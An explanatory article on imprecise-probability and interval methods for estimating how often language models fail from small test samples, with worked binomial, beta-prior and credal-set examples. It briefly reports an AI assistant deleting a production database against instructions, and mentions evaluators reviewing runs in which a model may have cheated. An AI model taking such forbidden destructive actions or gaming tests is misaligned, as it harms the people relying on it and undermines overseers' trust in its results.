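# Imprecise probability methods for estimating how often language models fail when tests are few

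## Failure rates, test samples and intended use

Imprecise probability is a branch of probability theory that describes uncertainty about a quantity with a set of probability distributions and reports the lowest and highest answers the set allows. Researchers have recently applied it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A bank that wants to use such a model for a particular job needs to know how often it will fail at that job, but may be able to pay for only a few hundred tests. If the model passes nearly all of them, many failure rates remain possible. A Bayesian calculation, which starts from a probability distribution over failure rates and updates it with the test results, can then give quite different answers depending on the starting distribution. Imprecise methods show this dependence by reporting the range of answers from a set of starting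 distributions.

### Tasks, failures and the operational profile

The unit counted is the task, meaning one self-contained use of the model that ends in success or failure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, treat a series of related prompts with one goal as one task. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the example of a customer-support model, for which a whole billing dispute might be one task. The assessor then has to decide beforehand whether handing the customer over to a human counts as success and how to classify a conversation that the customer abandons. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, similarly counts a thousand separate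 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

A language model fails a task when it does not deliver the service its user requires. Engineers can usually check a reactor's control software for failures against a written specification. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that language models have no such specification. People tend to use "failure" to mean either a factual error or an answer that differs from what a human expert would have said. A failure rate therefore holds only for a stated definition of failure and a stated scoring method.

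The failure rate, q, is the probability that the model fails on a task drawn at random from its intended use. "Intended use" is the part of this definition that people most easily skip. Software engineers give it a precise form, the operational profile: the probability distribution of the tasks that the system will meet in use. The same model has a different q under each profile. Zhao gives an example from the experiments of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions resemble the easier set nine times in ten faces a failure rate of about 13%; with the proportions reversed, it is about 41%. Nothing about the model has changed between the two users. (The mixes are invented. Nobody had measured how real users divide between the two kinds of question.)

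### Reliability, benchmark accuracy and safety

The American National Standards Institute defines software reliability as the probability of "failure-free software operation" over a specified time in a specified environment, and *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) gives the same definition. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues replace the time period with a number of future tasks for language models, since a chatbot acts only when someone gives it a task.

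Reliability differs from accuracy on a benchmark. In *New Report* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two meanings of an accuracy score. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the set, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider confidence intervals because they allow for the chance that a different selection of questions would have given a different score. Even generalized accuracy does not measure reliability if users' questions come from a different population. In Zhao's view, a benchmark can still contribute evidence if its sampling matches the intended use or if the assessor can argue for a connection between them.

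Many test sets do not aim at such a match. Their makers collect hard or suspicious cases to find faults, and such a set can be excellent for repair but nearly useless for estimating q. Zhao illustrates this with a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, where about a third of the observed faults would each cause trouble roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. Estimating q requires what Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, call statistical testing, in which a random process produces test cases with the same probabilities that they would have in actual use.

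Safety differs from reliability because it depends on how much harm failures do. A model that often words emails clumsily may be unreliable but safe, while a single failure can do serious harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database against instructions. A plain count of failures gives that event the same weight as a misplaced comma. An assessor can instead count only catastrophic failures. The mathematics stays the same, but q will be much smaller and therefore harder to measure.

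Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" more broadly, to cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their complaint about average success rates is fair, because an average cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same known tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. Users can work around the first kind of failure far more easily. The imprecise probability methods that researchers have so far applied to language models address the narrower question of how often failures occur.

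### The binomial model

Suppose an assessor draws n tasks independently from the operational profile, the model fails each with the same probability q, and the scoring is correct. The number of failures k then follows the binomial distribution:

P(k failures in n tasks) = C(n, k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n tasks are the failures. For example, with q = 0.1 and n = 10, the probability of no failures is 0.9^10, about 0.35, and the probability of exactly one failure is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9, about 0.39.

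The assumption that tests are independent needs defending. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, defended it for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor when sensor readings demand it. Such demands are far apart in time, and the system starts afresh after each shutdown, so neither the plant nor the program is likely to retain anything from one demand to the next. They called this an idealisation, but a reasonable one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the argument to language models. Within one conversation, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. If each task begins in a new session with no stored history, which most chatbots offer, earlier tasks cannot influence it. The argument does not apply to an agent that works for days with a running memory, and tests can depend on one another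 in subtler ways even across fresh sessions.

The binomial model can use the same q for every test even though tasks differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Before a task is drawn, the chance of picking one on which the language model will fail is q, and it is q again for the next draw. The binomial model does rule out running a single task six times and entering the results as six tests, because an assessor would learn a good deal about that task from them but much less about the profile.

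### Prior, posterior and the beta distribution

The binomial formula gives the probability of the test results for a known q, but an assessor has the results and wants to estimate q. A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution for q before the tests, multiplies it by the probability of the results at each value of q, and rescales so that the total is one. This gives the posterior, the distribution for q after the tests.

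For success-or-failure data the most convenient prior is the beta distribution. Beta(a, b), with a and b both positive, has a density proportional to

q^(a − 1) · (1 − q)^(b − 1)

and its mean is a / (a + b). The convenience lies in the exponents. Multiplying this density by q^k · (1 − q)^(n − k) only adds k to one exponent and n − k to the other, so the posterior is again a beta distribution:

Beta(a, b) → Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

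If the prior is Beta(1, 9), with mean 0.10, and the model fails 2 of 10 tasks, the posterior is Beta(3, 17), with mean 0.15. This is halfway between the prior mean and the observed failure rate of 0.20, because the prior's parameters sum to 10, which gives it the same weight as ten tests. If the model had failed 20 of 100 tasks, the posterior would be Beta(21, 89), with mean 0.19, and the prior would have little effect.

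The calculation leaves the assessor unsure of q for two reasons. The sample has only ten tasks, and another ten might have gone differently. The assessor also had to choose a prior, and a colleague with different but equally defensible expectations would have used different values of a and b. The spread of a single posterior expresses the sampling uncertainty but not the uncertainty from the choice of prior.

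Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues show the difference by estimating the probability of heads for a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10. A Beta(2, 2) prior gives a Beta(5, 9) posterior, with mean 0.36. If the assessor will commit only to a prior Beta(a, b) with a and b each between 1 and 3, the result is a set of posteriors with means from 4/14 to 6/14, or 0.29 to 0.43. (Their table prints a narrower range of 0.31 to 0.38, which must be a slip, because the set includes a = 1 with b = 3 and a = 3 with b = 1, which give the outer values.) Each posterior in the set still has a standard deviation of 0.12 or 0.13, so using a set adds a range for uncertainty about the prior, which the single estimate of 0.36 leaves out, but does not reduce sampling uncertainty.

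More tests narrow both the range of posterior means and each posterior. After 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, the same set of priors gives posterior means between 0.300 and 0.302, and each posterior is narrow. But Zhao stresses that the error from an unrepresentative profile or a biased judge is as large after 10,000 tasks as after 100.

### From a failure rate to a failure-free run

People who deploy a model often care less about q than about whether it will get through the coming month without a failure. If q is known and the tasks are independent, the probability of completing m tasks without any failure is

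(1 − q)^m

With q = 0.01 and m = 100, the probability of a failure-free run is about 0.37. A model that succeeds on 99% of tasks is thus more likely than not to fail at least once in the next hundred, and almost certain to fail at least once in the next thousand. The failure rate is one minus the probability of a failure-free run when m = 1.

When q is uncertain, the assessor has to average (1 − q)^m over the posterior, because putting the mean of q into the formula gives the wrong answer. If an assessor thinks q is equally likely to be 0 or 0.02, the mean is 0.01, as before, but the probability of a clean run of 100 tasks is the average of 1 and 0.13, about 0.57 rather than 0.37. Two assessors with the same expected failure rate can therefore give very different probabilities of a clean run.

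An upper limit on q does not settle the question either. Littlewood and Wright considered a regulator who is 99% confident that the reactor software fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. A 1% chance remains that the true rate lies anywhere between 0.001 and 1, and the limit contains no information about where in that range. They therefore called it dangerously misleading to treat the rate as one in a thousand from then on.

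### Why the tests are few

The reactor's owner had a simulator that could produce realistic demands, and could plan a test of 5,000 of them. Few assessors of language models can plan a test that large when the tasks are long or need an expert to score them. METR runs each task in its suite six times, which comes to roughly a thousand runs for each model. The runs should take about a day, but an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need fixing, and several people have to review the runs in which the model may have cheated.

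Tasks are scarcer than runs. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a human eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In May, The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported that only 5 of the 228 take 16 hours or more, too few for a stable measurement of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. METR's 95% confidence interval for the task length at which the model succeeds half the time ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. According to METR, finding the length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would require many more tasks, and any broken task would distort the result more. The shortage persists as models improve, because stronger models have to be tested on longer tasks and fail less often, so it takes more tasks to observe any failures.

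For example, a firm might draw 300 tasks at random from those its customers will request, run each in a fresh session, have an expert score every result, and find no failures (n = 300, k = 0). The observed failure rate is zero, but that is not a credible estimate of the true rate, q. A model with q = 0.001 would show no failures in such a test about 74% of the time, and a model with q = 0.01 would still do so about 5% of the time, even though it would fail ten times as often over a year of heavy use.

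After 300 tests with no failures, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes Beta(a, b + 300), with mean a / (a + b + 300). The tests add 300 to the denominator but leave the numerator at a, which the assessor chose before testing. If a and b are small compared with 300, doubling a nearly doubles the estimated failure rate.

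## Estimates that use one prior or none

An assessor who has seen 300 tasks and no failures needs an upper limit on the failure rate, q. A frequentist gets one from a confidence interval, which uses no prior. The method for computing 95% confidence intervals gives intervals that contain the true q in 95% of repeated samples, but it assigns no probability to q. A Bayesian picks one prior and computes a 95% credible interval, which contains q with 95% posterior probability. Both intervals are quick to compute, and they are nearly the same when a test has plenty of failures.

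### The normal approximation

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the usual frequentist approach for language models. He estimates what NIST calls generalized accuracy, by treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores roughly follows a normal distribution. For success-or-failure data, its standard error is

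SE = √( (k/n)(1 − k/n) / n )

and the 95% confidence interval is k/n ± 1.96 · SE. A model that fails 60 of 300 tasks has an observed failure rate of 0.20, a standard error of 0.023 and an interval from 0.155 to 0.245.

Miller also shows how much running each question several times reduces the variance of the average. That variance comes partly from the choice of questions and partly from the model's randomness on each question. Running every question K times divides only the second part by K. In his example, where the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, two runs cut the variance by a third, and six runs, the number METR uses, cut it by five-ninths. More runs can't cut it by more than two-thirds, so any further reduction requires new questions.

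The normal approximation works well with a few hundred tasks when a model fails a fifth of them, but it is unreliable when failures are rare. With no failures in 300 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero and a 95% interval from 0 to 0. With one failure, the interval runs from −0.0032 to 0.0099, although a failure rate cannot be negative. According to the binomial formula, if q is 0.01, the 95% interval from 300 tasks contains the true value only about 80% of the time. If q is 0.001, the figure is about 26%, because most such tests have no failures and give the interval from 0 to 0.

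### Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals

The normal interval fails here because it estimates the standard error from the observed rate. In 1927 the statistician Edwin Wilson kept the normal approximation but used the standard error that each candidate value of q would imply. His interval contains every q for which

|k/n − q| ≤ z · √(q(1 − q)/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in q, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

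( k + z²/2 ± (z/2) · √(4k(1 − k/n) + z²) ) / (n + z²)

With no failures, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²), which is 0.0126 for 300 tasks. With one failure in 300, it runs from 0.0006 to 0.0186. The interval never has zero width or extends below zero.

Clopper and Pearson (1934) dropped the normal approximation and used the binomial formula directly. Their upper limit is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures has dropped to a chosen small value. An assessor who only wants to know how high q could be can use a one-sided 95% bound and set that value at 5%. With no failures, the bound solves

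(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300 this is 0.0099. If the true rate were any higher, a test with no failures would have less than a 5% chance. (The two-sided interval allows 2.5% for each end, and its upper limit is 0.0122.) The method guarantees at least the stated coverage for every value of q. Because failures come in whole numbers, coverage can rarely be exactly 95%. It is usually higher, and the intervals are wider as a result.

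The rule of three approximates this bound simply enough for mental arithmetic. Since ln(0.05) is very nearly −3, and ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small, the equation becomes nq ≈ 3 and the bound is about 3/n. For 300 clean tasks, the bound is about 0.01. A bound of one in a thousand requires about 3,000 clean tasks, and one in ten thousand requires about 30,000. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so a bound of one in a thousand requires about 4,600 clean tasks, roughly the scale of the 5,000-demand reactor test that Littlewood and Wright described.

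An assessor needs at least 299 tasks with no failures to bring the 95% upper bound on the failure rate below 0.01, or 473 tasks if the test is planned from the start to tolerate one failure.

### Uniform and Jeffreys priors

A Bayesian who does not want to favour any failure rate often starts from the uniform distribution, Beta(1, 1), which has the same density at every q between 0 and 1. After 300 clean tasks the posterior is Beta(1, 301). Its mean is 1/302, about 0.0033, and 95% of its probability lies below 0.0099. The agreement with the Clopper–Pearson bound is no accident, since the posterior bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/301), the same formula with one extra task. (The two ends of a Clopper–Pearson interval are themselves posterior percentiles, though each end corresponds to a different prior.)

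The other common choice is Jeffreys' prior, Beta(½, ½). Harold Jeffreys derived it by requiring that the rule for producing the prior give equivalent answers whether the assessor measures failure by q, by the odds of failure or on some other scale. The uniform distribution does not meet this requirement, because a distribution that is flat in q is not flat in the odds. Jeffreys' prior puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform distribution does. After 300 clean tasks, its posterior is Beta(0.5, 300.5), with a mean of 0.0017 and a 95% bound of 0.0064.

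Here are the one-sided 95% upper bounds on q from each method after 300 tasks:

| Method | No failures | 1 failure | 10 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0 | 0.0088 | 0.0504 |
| Wilson | 0.0089 | 0.0148 | 0.0550 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.0099 | 0.0157 | 0.0559 |
| Uniform prior | 0.0099 | 0.0157 | 0.0557 |
| Jeffreys' prior | 0.0064 | 0.0130 | 0.0538 |

A frequentist can reasonably object to Jeffreys' bound of 0.0064. If the true failure rate were 0.0065, a model would complete 300 tasks without a failure 14% of the time, and the bound would be too low each time. The "95%" bound would then hold in only 86% of tests. A Bayesian can correctly reply that a posterior bound has 95% coverage on average over the prior, not necessarily for each value of q, but this will satisfy only someone who accepts the prior.

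### Coverage in simulated and real tests

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared such intervals on simulated tests with known success rates. They drew 100 success rates from a uniform distribution and, for each rate, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated this five times. For every test, they computed intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5% and counted how many contained the true rate.

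Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results thousands of times to see how much their average varies, also fell short of its stated coverage. It cannot help after a test with no failures, because every resample of 300 successes also contains only successes. Wilson intervals and credible intervals from a uniform prior stayed close to the stated coverage at every test size. Clopper–Pearson intervals contained the true value more often than stated, which Bowyer and colleagues criticize as inefficient.

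The good result for the uniform prior was certain in advance, though, because credible intervals have exactly the stated coverage on average when the true rates are drawn from the same prior used to compute the intervals. The additional simulations in which Bowyer and colleagues kept the uniform prior but drew mostly strong or mostly weak models are therefore better evidence. In those, Bayesian coverage was generally at least as high as the normal interval's and often better, especially on small tests, although matching or beating the normal interval is a lower standard than reaching 95%.

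Averaging over uniformly drawn success rates also hides how well the intervals perform when the rate is near 0% or 100%, since only about one simulated model in a hundred fails less than 1% of the time. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) instead fixed twelve success rates between 2% and 98% and simulated 2,000 tests in each setting. He then took small samples of real results from large benchmarks and treated the score on the whole benchmark as the true score. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for success-or-failure data.

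| Interval | Simulated data, average | Simulated data, worst setting | Real data, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 82.6% | 16.6% | 90.6% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 95.8% |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 95.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 97.5% |

The normal interval did worst on the smallest tests, averaging 69.1% coverage on simulated tests of 15 questions, compared with 91.3% on those of 100. A model that fails 2% of the time has about a 74% chance of passing all 15 questions, in which case the interval has zero width.

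Wilson and Jeffreys intervals performed almost equally well. Arawjo compared them more finely using an interval score, which is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value, so lower is better. Jeffreys scored slightly better on simulated data (0.239 against 0.244) and Wilson on real data (0.285 against 0.289). Arawjo recommends Wilson only because he prefers to use frequentist methods throughout.

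For ordinary evaluations, either the Wilson or the Jeffreys interval seems adequate. For rare and serious failures, worst-case coverage matters more than average coverage, and only Clopper–Pearson kept its worst-case coverage at or above the stated level. The direction of the error matters too. With 300 tasks, the coverage of the two-sided Wilson interval drops to about 84% when the true rate is just under 0.0006, because a single failure is enough to push the lower end above the true rate. That error makes the model look worse than it is, which is usually safer than making it look better. After no failures in 300 tasks, Jeffreys' upper bound of 0.0064 can err only by being too low, which makes the model look better than it is.

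### Grouped tasks and partial pooling

Many test sets come in groups, such as several questions about one passage or one question in many languages. A model that misreads the passage may get all its questions wrong, so ten questions about it carry less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller handles this with a clustered standard error. For each pair of questions in the same group, he multiplies the two scores' deviations from the overall average. He then sums these products, divides by n², where n is the number of questions, and adds the result to the usual squared standard error. When scores within a group tend to be similar, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

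He computed both the clustered and the ordinary standard errors for models made by Anthropic, his employer. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, the two differed by only 10%. A test whose standard error is three times as large is only as precise as an independent sample about a ninth of its size.

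Clustered standard errors still rely on the normal approximation, and they gave poor coverage on small tests in the simulations of Bowyer and colleagues. An assessor may also want a failure rate for each group of tasks, not only for the whole test. If 300 tasks fall into ten groups of 30, the overall rate can hide a group on which the model does badly. Ten separate estimates would show it, but each would be based on only 30 tasks.

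Partial pooling is a compromise in which the results in one task group inform the estimates for related groups. It assumes that the groups' failure rates come from a common distribution, for example Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν), where μ is the average failure rate and ν measures how alike the groups are. If μ and ν are known, the estimate for a group with k_j failures in n_j tasks is

(k_j + μν) / (n_j + ν)

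Suppose μ = 0.10 and ν = 30. A group with 6 failures in 30 tasks gets an estimate of 0.15, halfway between its own rate of 0.20 and the average. A group with no failures in 30 tasks gets 0.05, but one with no failures in 5 tasks gets 0.086, because so few results barely move the estimate from the average. In practice, μ and ν are unknown. A hierarchical Bayesian model puts priors on them and estimates them together with the groups' failure rates. The more similar the groups' results are, the more strongly the model pulls their estimates together.

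Bowyer and colleagues used a model of this kind for grouped questions, and it was the only method they tried that had the right coverage at every sample size. (They had generated the data from the same model, so the caveat about their uniform prior applies here too.)

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, turned hierarchical modelling into a general framework for AI evaluation. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose evaluations are expensive and often nested, with repeated attempts inside tasks and tasks inside subject areas. With HiBayES, an analyst can model the log-odds of failure, log(q/(1 − q)), as a baseline plus effects such as those of the language model, the subject area and the individual task. Fitting this hierarchical model gives one joint posterior for all these quantities, from which the analyst can calculate a subject area's failure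 rate with its credible interval, or the probability that one language model is better than another.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 follow-up, supports the approach with comparisons on question-and-answer benchmarks and an agentic benchmark, where models carry out tasks over many steps. Methods that ignored the grouping gave estimates on both that were biased enough to suggest differences between models that might not exist. A bootstrap that resamples whole groups accounted for the grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially with the data available. The hierarchical models were less biased on the question-and-answer benchmarks and the most stable on the agentic one, where their estimate of how much reasoning helps was four times less sensitive to the data than the bootstrap's. Stability is weaker evidence than lack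 of bias, because a strong prior also keeps estimates stable.

NIST compared models of the same family with simpler averages. It found that both gave similar accuracy estimates, but that the models quantified the uncertainty in those estimates more efficiently when they were well specified. NIST also notes that the models require more assumptions about the data, some of which analysts can check.

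HiBayES is probably the strongest single-prior method for grouped evaluations. But its posterior depends on the priors for μ and ν, most heavily when failures are scarce. For example, with ten groups of 30 tasks, no failures in any group, and μ held at 0.003, the estimated failure rate for each group is 0.00075 if ν is 10 and 0.0027 if ν is 300. The test results are only about one and a half times as probable when ν is 10 as when it is 300, so they are weak evidence for choosing between estimates that differ almost fourfold.

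### Ranking models from a few questions

An assessor who only wants to know which model is better needs less data. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ran six OpenAI models ten times on each of 50 questions. They used Bayes' rule, with a uniform prior over ability, to place five other models among the six, and repeated this with 30, 20, 10 and 5 questions. With 20 questions, the most likely position for each model still had a probability of at least 65%. With 10 or fewer, no position for DeepSeek-R1 had a probability above 50%.

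*Don't Pass@k* (2025) presents a related method that can also handle partial credit. It uses a Dirichlet prior, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes, and ranks one model above another only when their credible intervals do not overlap. On simulated data and mathematics competitions, its rankings settled with fewer samples than those from Pass@k, a common score that counts a question as solved if any of k attempts succeeds.

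None of this gives a failure rate for a particular use. Xiao and colleagues picked questions that at least one but no more than half of a group of recent models could answer. This ranks models efficiently, but the resulting success rates have little to do with what any user will see.

### The prior after a clean test

Bowyer and colleagues chose uniform priors so that the test results alone would determine the error bars. This is nearly true with ten failures in 300 tasks, where the bound from a uniform prior is about 3% higher than the one from Jeffreys' prior. The difference grows to about 20% with one failure and about 55% with none.

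A uniform prior also assumes more than it appears to. It gives a 50% probability that the model fails more than half its tasks and only a 1% probability that it fails fewer than one in a hundred. Few people who are about to deploy a model believe that. An assessor could use a more realistic prior, perhaps based on an earlier version of the model. For example, Beta(1, 99) has a mean of 0.01 and counts as much as 100 tests. After 300 tasks without a failure, it gives an upper bound of 0.0075. Bowyer and colleagues grant that prior knowledge can tighten the intervals, but they argue that it is usually unavailable or unreliable, and that a badly chosen prior introduces bias.

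Frequentist bounds avoid the choice, but they cannot give the probability of a failure-free run. The Clopper–Pearson bound of 0.0099 supports only a worst case: for another 300 tasks, that probability is at least 0.05, with 95% confidence. An actual probability requires a posterior, and so a prior. After n clean tasks, the uniform prior gives

P(no failures in the next m tasks) = (n + 1) / (n + 1 + m)

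or 0.50 for n = m = 300. Jeffreys' prior gives 0.71. Over the next 1,000 tasks, the uniform prior gives 0.23 and Jeffreys' prior 0.48, from the same 300 test results.

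## Sets of priors and the bounds they give

An assessor with no good reason to choose between the uniform prior and Jeffreys' prior can use both, add others that seem equally defensible, and report the range of results.

### Lower and upper probability

Such a collection is a credal set, a set of probability distributions that are all compatible with what the assessor is willing to assert. The lower probability of a claim is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. (If the probabilities approach a limit without reaching it, the limit counts.)

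Suppose two engineers know a model equally well. One puts the probability that q is below 0.01 at 0.7, and the other puts it at 0.9. An assessor who cannot choose between them gives the claim a lower probability of 0.7 and an upper probability of 0.9. The engineers' probabilities for the opposite claim, that q is at least 0.01, are 0.3 and 0.1, so its lower probability is 0.1. The upper probability of a claim is always one minus the lower probability of its opposite, here 0.9 = 1 − 0.1.

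Ordinary probability is the special case in which the two bounds are equal. Bounds of 0 and 1 express a complete lack of knowledge. In *Imprecise Reliability*, Coolen and Utkin also describe the bounds as prices for a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true. The lower probability is the highest price at which the assessor would buy the bet, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which she would sell it. Between those prices she does neither, whereas a Bayesian with a single prior has one price at which he would take either side.

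The assessor uses Bayes' rule to update each prior in the set with the test results, then finds the lowest and highest estimates that the posteriors give.

### Walley's reasons for using sets

The statistician Peter Walley worked out the theory in a 1991 book, where he gives many reasons why a single probability is too restrictive. Coolen and Utkin consider the most important reasons for reliability to be that assessors often know little about the quantity of interest and that their sources may seem to conflict.

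A tutorial by Bernard (2006), *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, adds that a single prior can give the same prediction whether the assessor has no evidence or a good deal of it. With a uniform prior, the probability that the model fails the next task is 0.5 before any tests. It is still 0.5 after the model fails 100 of 200 tasks, even though the posterior for q is much narrower. With Walley's set of priors, the prediction runs from 0 to 1 before the tests and, in the set's narrower version, from 0.498 to 0.502 after them.

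Walley's other argument, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, concerns how people sort outcomes into categories. He considers a bag of coloured marbles whose contents are completely unknown. Someone predicting the next colour may not even know which colours are possible, so he argues that the prediction should not depend on how that person lists them. Uniform priors fail this requirement. An assessor who records only successes and failures, and sees 300 successes and no failures, gets a mean failure rate of 1/302, or 0.0033. If she divides failures into wrong answers and refusals and puts a uniform prior on the three outcomes, the same data give a mean rate for both kinds of failure together of 2/303, or 0.0066, about twice the first estimate.

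In *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) follow Walley in characterising ignorance by two principles. An ignorant person should treat all possible outcomes alike, and the probability of an event should not change when someone divides or merges the outcomes around it. Walley proved that the only coherent model satisfying both principles gives every event that is neither certain nor impossible a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1, so no single distribution can satisfy them both.

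### The imprecise beta model

The set of all possible priors, the obvious choice for an ignorant assessor, is useless because test results cannot narrow its bounds. It includes priors that put all their probability on a single value of q, such as 0.001, 0.5 or 0.999, and no test result can change them. However many tasks the model completes, the posterior means still range from 0 to 1.

Walley's compromise is near-ignorance: a set of priors that gives the next outcome a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1 before any tests, but can still learn from data. (Conservative Bayesian inference restricts the set differently, by keeping only the priors that satisfy a few stated beliefs.) For a success-or-failure process, he rewrote the parameters of the beta distribution as a = st and b = s(1 − t). Here t is the prior mean, and s, the learning constant, is the weight of the prior counted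 in imaginary tests. The imprecise beta model fixes s and includes every value of t:

{ Beta(st, s(1 − t)) : 0 < t < 1 }

Each prior in the set gives a probability of t that the first task fails. Since t can be anywhere between 0 and 1, so can that probability. After k failures in n tasks, the posterior is

Beta(k + st, n − k + s(1 − t))

with mean (k + st) / (n + s). The mean increases with t, so letting t approach 0 and then 1 gives the lower and upper bounds:

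k / (n + s)  to  (k + s) / (n + s)

The lower bound is the failure rate the assessor would get by adding s imaginary successes to the n real tests, and the upper bound is the rate from adding s imaginary failures instead. If k of the real tests failed, the bounds are k / (n + s) and (k + s) / (n + s). The range between them always contains the observed failure rate, k/n. Its width is s / (n + s), which is 1 before testing and one half after s tests.

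The imprecise Dirichlet model extends this to any number of outcomes. If outcome j occurred n_j times, the bounds on its probability are n_j / (n + s) and (n_j + s) / (n + s). Neither formula depends on the number of categories, so splitting failures into wrong answers and refusals leaves the bounds on the total failure rate unchanged. In Walley's example, someone draws six marbles, one of them red. With s = 2, the probability that the next marble is red lies between 1/8 and 3/8, regardless of how many colours are listed as possible.

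The set does contain some information about q. For a known q, the probability that exactly one of the first two tasks fails is 2q(1 − q), which can be as high as 0.5. Averaged over any prior in the set with s = 1, this probability is at most 0.25. Each of these priors therefore makes two matching outcomes at least three times as likely as two different ones, before the assessor runs any tests. This is why the set is said to express near-ignorance rather than complete ignorance. Piatti and colleagues explain that learning is possible because the set leaves some quantities completely open but not others.

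### Bounds after a clean test

After 300 tasks with no failures, the posteriors are Beta(st, 300 + s(1 − t)). For t near 0, almost all the probability is close to q = 0. As t approaches 1, the posterior approaches Beta(s, 300), which gives the cautious end of every range in this table.

| Quantity after no failures in 300 tasks | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of q | 0 to 0.0033 | 0 to 0.0066 |
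| Highest 95% upper bound on q | 0.0099 | 0.0157 |
| Probability that q is below 0.01 | 0.95 to 1 | 0.80 to 1 |
| Probability that q is below 0.001 | 0.26 to 1 | 0.04 to 1 |
| Probability of no failures in the next 100 tasks | 0.75 to 1 | 0.56 to 1 |
| Probability of no failures in the next 1,000 tasks | 0.23 to 1 | 0.05 to 1 |

The bound of 0.0099 for s = 1 is the Clopper–Pearson bound. The density of Beta(1, n) is n(1 − q)^(n − 1), so the probability that q exceeds x is (1 − x)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives Clopper and Pearson's equation for the bound after a clean test. The agreement holds for any number of failures. As t approaches 1, the 95th percentile of the posterior approaches the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound, and as t approaches 0, the 5th percentile approaches the lower one. The two ends of a Clopper–Pearson interval therefore correspond to different priors, which are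 the two extremes of Walley's set with s = 1. An assessor can read the frequentist bound of 0.0099 as a Bayesian bound that holds with at least 95% posterior probability under every prior in the set.

Bernard traces the idea of using a set of priors to a 1964 paper by Thatcher on predicting future counts. Thatcher found that no single prior makes both the upper and lower Bayesian limits match the frequentist ones, and suggested dropping the restriction to one prior.

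The same set of priors also gives bounds that span the different answers frequentists can reach from the same data. In Bernard's example, ten trials produce eight successes, and the question is whether the true success rate is above one half. A frequentist calculates how probable such an extreme result would be if the rate were exactly one half. This probability ranges from 0.011 to 0.055, on either side of the usual 5% threshold, depending on whether the tester had planned to stop after ten trials, the eighth success or the second failure, and on whether the calculation includes the observed result or only more extreme ones. The imprecise beta model with s = 1 gives the hypothesis that the rate is one half or less a lower probability of 0.011 and an upper probability of 0.055. These bounds do not depend on what the tester had planned, which is convenient for anyone who tests language models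 until the money runs out.

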